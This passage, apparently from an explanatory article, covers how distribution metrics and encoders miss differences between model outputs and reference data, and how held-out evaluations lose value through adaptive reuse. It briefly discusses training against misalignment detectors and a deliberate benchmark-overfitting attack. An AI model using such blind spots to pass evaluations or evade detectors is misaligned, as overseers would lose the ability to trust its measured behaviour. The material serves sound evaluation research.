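| Dangerous advice | 0.1% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Harmless: paraphrase | – | 20% | 50% | 50% |
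| Harmless: bullet points | – | Never | 10% | 10% |

Only word counts detect the stock opening and the missing articles at the required rates. Exchanged answers are detected only by the measure that includes the questions, and only at a rate of 10%, not the required 5%. As shown earlier, halving the detectable rate takes four times as many outputs, so 4,000 answers from each chatbot would be enough. All three measures are impractical for detecting dangerous advice, because lowering the detectable rate from 5% to 0.1% would take 2,500 times as many answers, or 2.5 million from each chatbot. None of the measures detects exchanged doses, however common they are, so the company needs a separate check that compares doses with a reliable source.

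Both embedding measures react to bullet points, though less often than to the stock opening, so an alarm from either could be due to formatting. The company could strip the formatting before computing the embeddings and then repeat the test.

### Mixing two collections of text

Kour, Ackerman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Measuring Tools*, tested text metrics with gradual mixtures instead of damaged texts. From two collections of short texts on different subjects, they made 12 mixtures of 100 texts each, ranging from all of one collection to all of the other. The true distance between any two mixtures is unknown, but some pairs should clearly be closer than others. For example, the second and third mixtures should be closer together than the first and fourth. The 12 mixtures give 6,053 such comparisons, and the table shows the share that each metric got right, where guessing would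 score about 0.5.

| Metric | Banking questions and assistant requests | Flight bookings and Yahoo questions |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.852 | 0.935 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.810 | 0.904 |
| MAUVE | 0.888 | 0.977 |
| Density and coverage | 0.863 | 0.601 |
| Precision and recall | 0.688 | 0.467 |
| Trained classifier | 0.701 | 0.827 |

Density and coverage, both based on nearest neighbors, almost matched MAUVE on the first pair of collections but did little better than chance on the second. A measure that works well on one kind of text may therefore not work well on another.

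Kour and colleagues conclude that newer metrics better detect differences in meaning, while classical ones respond more to the surface of the text. The mixtures alone can't show this, because texts on different subjects also use different words. That overlap helps explain why word frequencies did so well.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence. Kour and colleagues trained a language model on one collection in many short rounds and generated about 1,000 texts after each, which should have come steadily closer to the originals. Word frequencies tracked this improvement less well than the other metrics did. On the Zipf metric, which compares how quickly word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones, the distance even grew. That growth may reflect a real difference in vocabulary. In the original banking questions, the number of distinct words divided by the total was 0.299. The ratio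 was 0.295 after the first round of training and 0.322 after the fortieth, so the texts moved further from the originals in their variety of words while moving closer in meaning. The researchers used only one encoder and short English texts.

### Changing one attribute of a face

In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023) used planted changes to compare encoders. They generated 1,427 plain faces and changed a single attribute in each, such as by adding a hat or wrinkles. They then used the Fréchet distance with six encoders to compare pairs of 1,000-face sets, making the attribute increasingly common in one set. In another experiment, they blurred one region of real portraits.

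| Encoder | What the network learned to do | Strong reaction to | Weak reaction to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Predict ImageNet classes | Hats | Blurred eyes, skin texture, expression |
| SwAV | Group ImageNet images without labels | Hats | Blurred eyes, nose and mouth |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | Every change tested | – |
| FairFace | Predict race, age and gender | Skin tone, hair length | Blurred eyes, nose and mouth |
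| SwAV, trained on portraits | Group portraits without labels | Skin tone | Blurred eyes, nose and mouth |
| Identity | Recognize the same person | Blurred nose | Hair length |

Encoders trained on faces did not necessarily capture every part of a face. Kabra and Balakrishnan suggest that each network keeps the information its task requires. For example, hair length helps predict gender, but a network that recognizes individuals should ignore it.

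The encoder also changed the ranking of real generators. With Inception, StyleGAN2 had a Fréchet distance of 3.1 and a diffusion model had 10.0. With the identity encoder, StyleGAN2 had 17.8 and the diffusion model 6.9, possibly because the diffusion model produced a wider range of people.

Adding eyeglasses also made the skin more wrinkled, because the editing model had learned that older people wear glasses more often. Some of the reaction to eyeglasses may therefore be a reaction to age.

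### What a combination can detect

An evaluator who flags a difference when any of several measures detects it will miss only the differences that all of them miss, so the measures need to miss different errors. For example, adding CLIP to Inception would help detect blurred eyes, but adding SwAV would not, because SwAV and Inception were both trained on ImageNet and are largely insensitive to this error.

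As with MMDAgg, which combines several kernels, using more measures requires stricter limits and so lowers the power against some errors. *What FID Hides* measured this trade-off for ZID, its combination of six statistics. For each statistic, the test calculates roughly how likely chance is to produce a value at least as extreme. It sorts these six probabilities from smallest to largest, r₁ to r₆, and computes

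q = min (6rᵢ/i), for i = 1, …, 6.

If the probabilities are 0.004, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, q is 6 × 0.004 = 0.024. Only the smallest probability affects q, so the other five can't cancel one strong signal. Shuffling the labels of the images shows how small q must be to raise an alarm.

The paper planted eight kinds of change in the Inception features of real photographs and compared ZID with 12 existing measures, using 200 images in each set. ZID had a power of at least 0.70 against every change, while each of the 12 others had a power of 0.08 or less against at least one. But FID did better than ZID when the generated set lacked two of ten classes of photograph, with a power of 0.93 compared with 0.85.

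The results cover only the changes and strengths chosen for the paper, so other errors might give different results. All six statistics also use the same Inception features, so combining them can't recover anything those features leave out.

### Counting the differences that remain

The earlier argument about training on average features applies to any combination of measures, and it also shows how many independent differences they miss.

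Suppose a model has N possible outputs. A change in its behavior is a list of N numbers, h₁ to h_N, that gives the change in each output's probability. Let fⱼ(i) be the value of feature j for output i. A set of measures that depends only on the averages of m features misses the change if

Σ hᵢ = 0 and Σ hᵢfⱼ(i) = 0 for j = 1, …, m.

These are m + 1 linear equations in N unknowns, so their solutions form a space of at least N − 1 − m dimensions. As before, if the reference probabilities are all positive, a small enough multiple of any nonzero solution is a change to them that none of the measures detects.

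The earlier quiz example has four possible outputs, since each answer is sure or unsure and correct or wrong. A kernel that scores sureness and correctness separately uses two averages, which leaves 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 direction undetectable. In that direction, the probabilities of "sure and correct" and "unsure and wrong" fall while the other two rise by the same amount. The new model differed from the reference in exactly this way. Adding the average of a third feature, whether sureness and correctness agree, leaves no direction undetectable.

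Real models have far too many possible outputs for this. A Fréchet distance on 2,048 features depends on 2,048 means and 2,098,176 variances and covariances, or about 2.1 million averages. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can write more than 16 billion texts of just two tokens. Even a thousand such distances, each with its own encoder, would depend on only about 2.1 billion averages. A characteristic kernel avoids this limit because it can use infinitely many features, but many of them have too little weight to matter in a finite sample.

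Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove a related result about fairness in *The Pokémon Theorem*. Many fairness criteria require some average, such as the rate of positive decisions, to be equal in two groups of people. They show that if the data can take infinitely many values, then for any finite list of m such criteria, two groups can satisfy all of them and still have different distributions. Their proof changes the probabilities of m + 2 separate regions of the data, subject to m + 1 equations. If the data can take only N values, N − 1 well-chosen criteria are enough to ensure that the distributions are the same, which agrees with the count above.

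If the m most variable features of a kernel have equal averages, the remaining difference, measured by the MMD, is at most 2√λ, where λ is the variance of the next most variable feature. For a Gaussian kernel, the variances add up to at most one, so λ is at most 1/(m + 1) and the MMD is at most 2/√(m + 1). But a serious failure can still produce a small MMD. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs has an MMD of at most 0.0014, so ruling it out with this bound would take at least two million matching features. Variances often shrink much faster than in this worst case. In data on US criminal defendants, the remaining difference between Black and white defendants was too small to measure after just two criteria.

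If an evaluator cares only about 20 rates, 20 averages are enough to check them. The evaluator can also use these averages to test whether the listed features explain a measured distance. Suppose the 20 features have length one and are at right angles to one another in the kernel's feature space, and each average differs by at most 0.01 between the two distributions. Together they account for at most 20 × 0.01² = 0.002 of squared MMD. If squared MMD is 0.010, at least 80% of it comes from differences that are not on the list.

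### Held-out measures

A held-out measure, which developers keep out of training and model selection, can reveal errors that a model learned because the training measure missed or rewarded them. The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses an analogy to explain why training against a test makes it less informative. If a passer-by correctly translates a French phrase, that is good evidence that they speak French, unless they saw the phrase on a poster beforehand and had time to look it up.

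A test kept out of training can still be a poor one. Suppose 1% of candidate models are aligned, meaning they have the goals their developers intended, and aligned models are twice as likely as others to pass. Then only about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that when developers choose what to leave out of training, they also decide what they will still be able to measure.

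A held-out measure becomes less reliable when its results influence later choices. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains the problem for held-out data. Suppose a developer tries 100 changes that have no real effect and keeps each one that raises the score. If chance moves the score with a standard deviation of one point, about 50 changes pass, with an average gain of 0.8 points. If their effects are additive, they appear to raise the score by about 40 points in total, but the gain disappears on new data. Choosing the best of 100 finished models would gain only about 2.5 points by chance.

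One remedy is to give developers less information. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout method compares a result on the developer's own data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that. Otherwise, the developer receives a value with random noise added. Developers can then make a very large number of checks, as long as they don't overfit too often.

Reporting many scores makes the problem worse. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards whose users can weight several criteria as they like. In the worst case, the test set size needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the number of criteria is fixed. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to that logarithm, the size needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000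 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 random submissions to build one final entry. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had beaten it on every task. The final entry then won on the reused test data but not on new data in 95% of trials. The rate was 49% when the attacker saw only new records for the average score. Ordinary developers may not do anything like this deliberate attack, and Allouah and Duchi cite a review of more than 100 machine learning competitions that found little serious overfitting. Still, an evaluator who holds out several encoders has a reason to report one combined result instead of a score for each.

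If data are scarce, an evaluator can split them repeatedly, selecting a model or prompt on one part and scoring it on the other. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) averages the results over many such splits. This separates selection from evaluation for one round of development, but the scores still become less reliable if developers use them to plan the next version.

New data don't help if developers have adapted to the measure. If they choose training settings by the scores of a held-out encoder, those scores will probably show the same improvement on new images, even if the model makes errors that the encoder ignores. The developers then need a different encoder, preferably one that learned a different task from different data.

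### New comparisons, detectors and human review

After a model is finished, an evaluator can train a new classifier or kernel to separate its outputs from the reference. The model can't have adapted to this classifier or kernel, because neither existed during its training. Like the learned kernels described earlier, this comparison needs enough outputs for both training and testing. When *What FID Hides* dropped two of ten classes, a classifier test with 200 images on each side had a power of 0.15, compared with 0.93 for FID. A trained comparison may also rely on a harmless difference such as formatting, so the evaluator has to check which difference it used.

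Each rare and severe failure needs its own detector. About 3,000 outputs are enough to find a failure that occurs once in 1,000, but only if the detector catches every case. The forum post *calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something different if a test catches 60% of failures than if it catches 99%. If the test never flags a good output, the true failure rate is 5% in the first case and about 3% in the second. With a detector that catches 60%, the evaluator needs about 5,000 outputs instead of 3,000. Evaluators can estimate the share of failures a detector catches by planting some, but the estimate will be too high if planted failures are easier to recognize than real ones. A detector also can't find a kind of failure that nobody thought to look for.

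People can notice such failures, but reviewing outputs is slow and expensive. Kour and colleagues add that human judgments can be inconsistent or swayed by features such as length, and that people struggle to compare two large collections. A reviewer who reads 200 random outputs has only an 18% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

Reviewers can use their time better by reading the outputs that an MMD measure identifies as most typical of one collection and least typical of the other. They can then judge whether the difference matters, which they can't learn from the distance alone. They should also read some outputs chosen at random, because the measure can miss differences.
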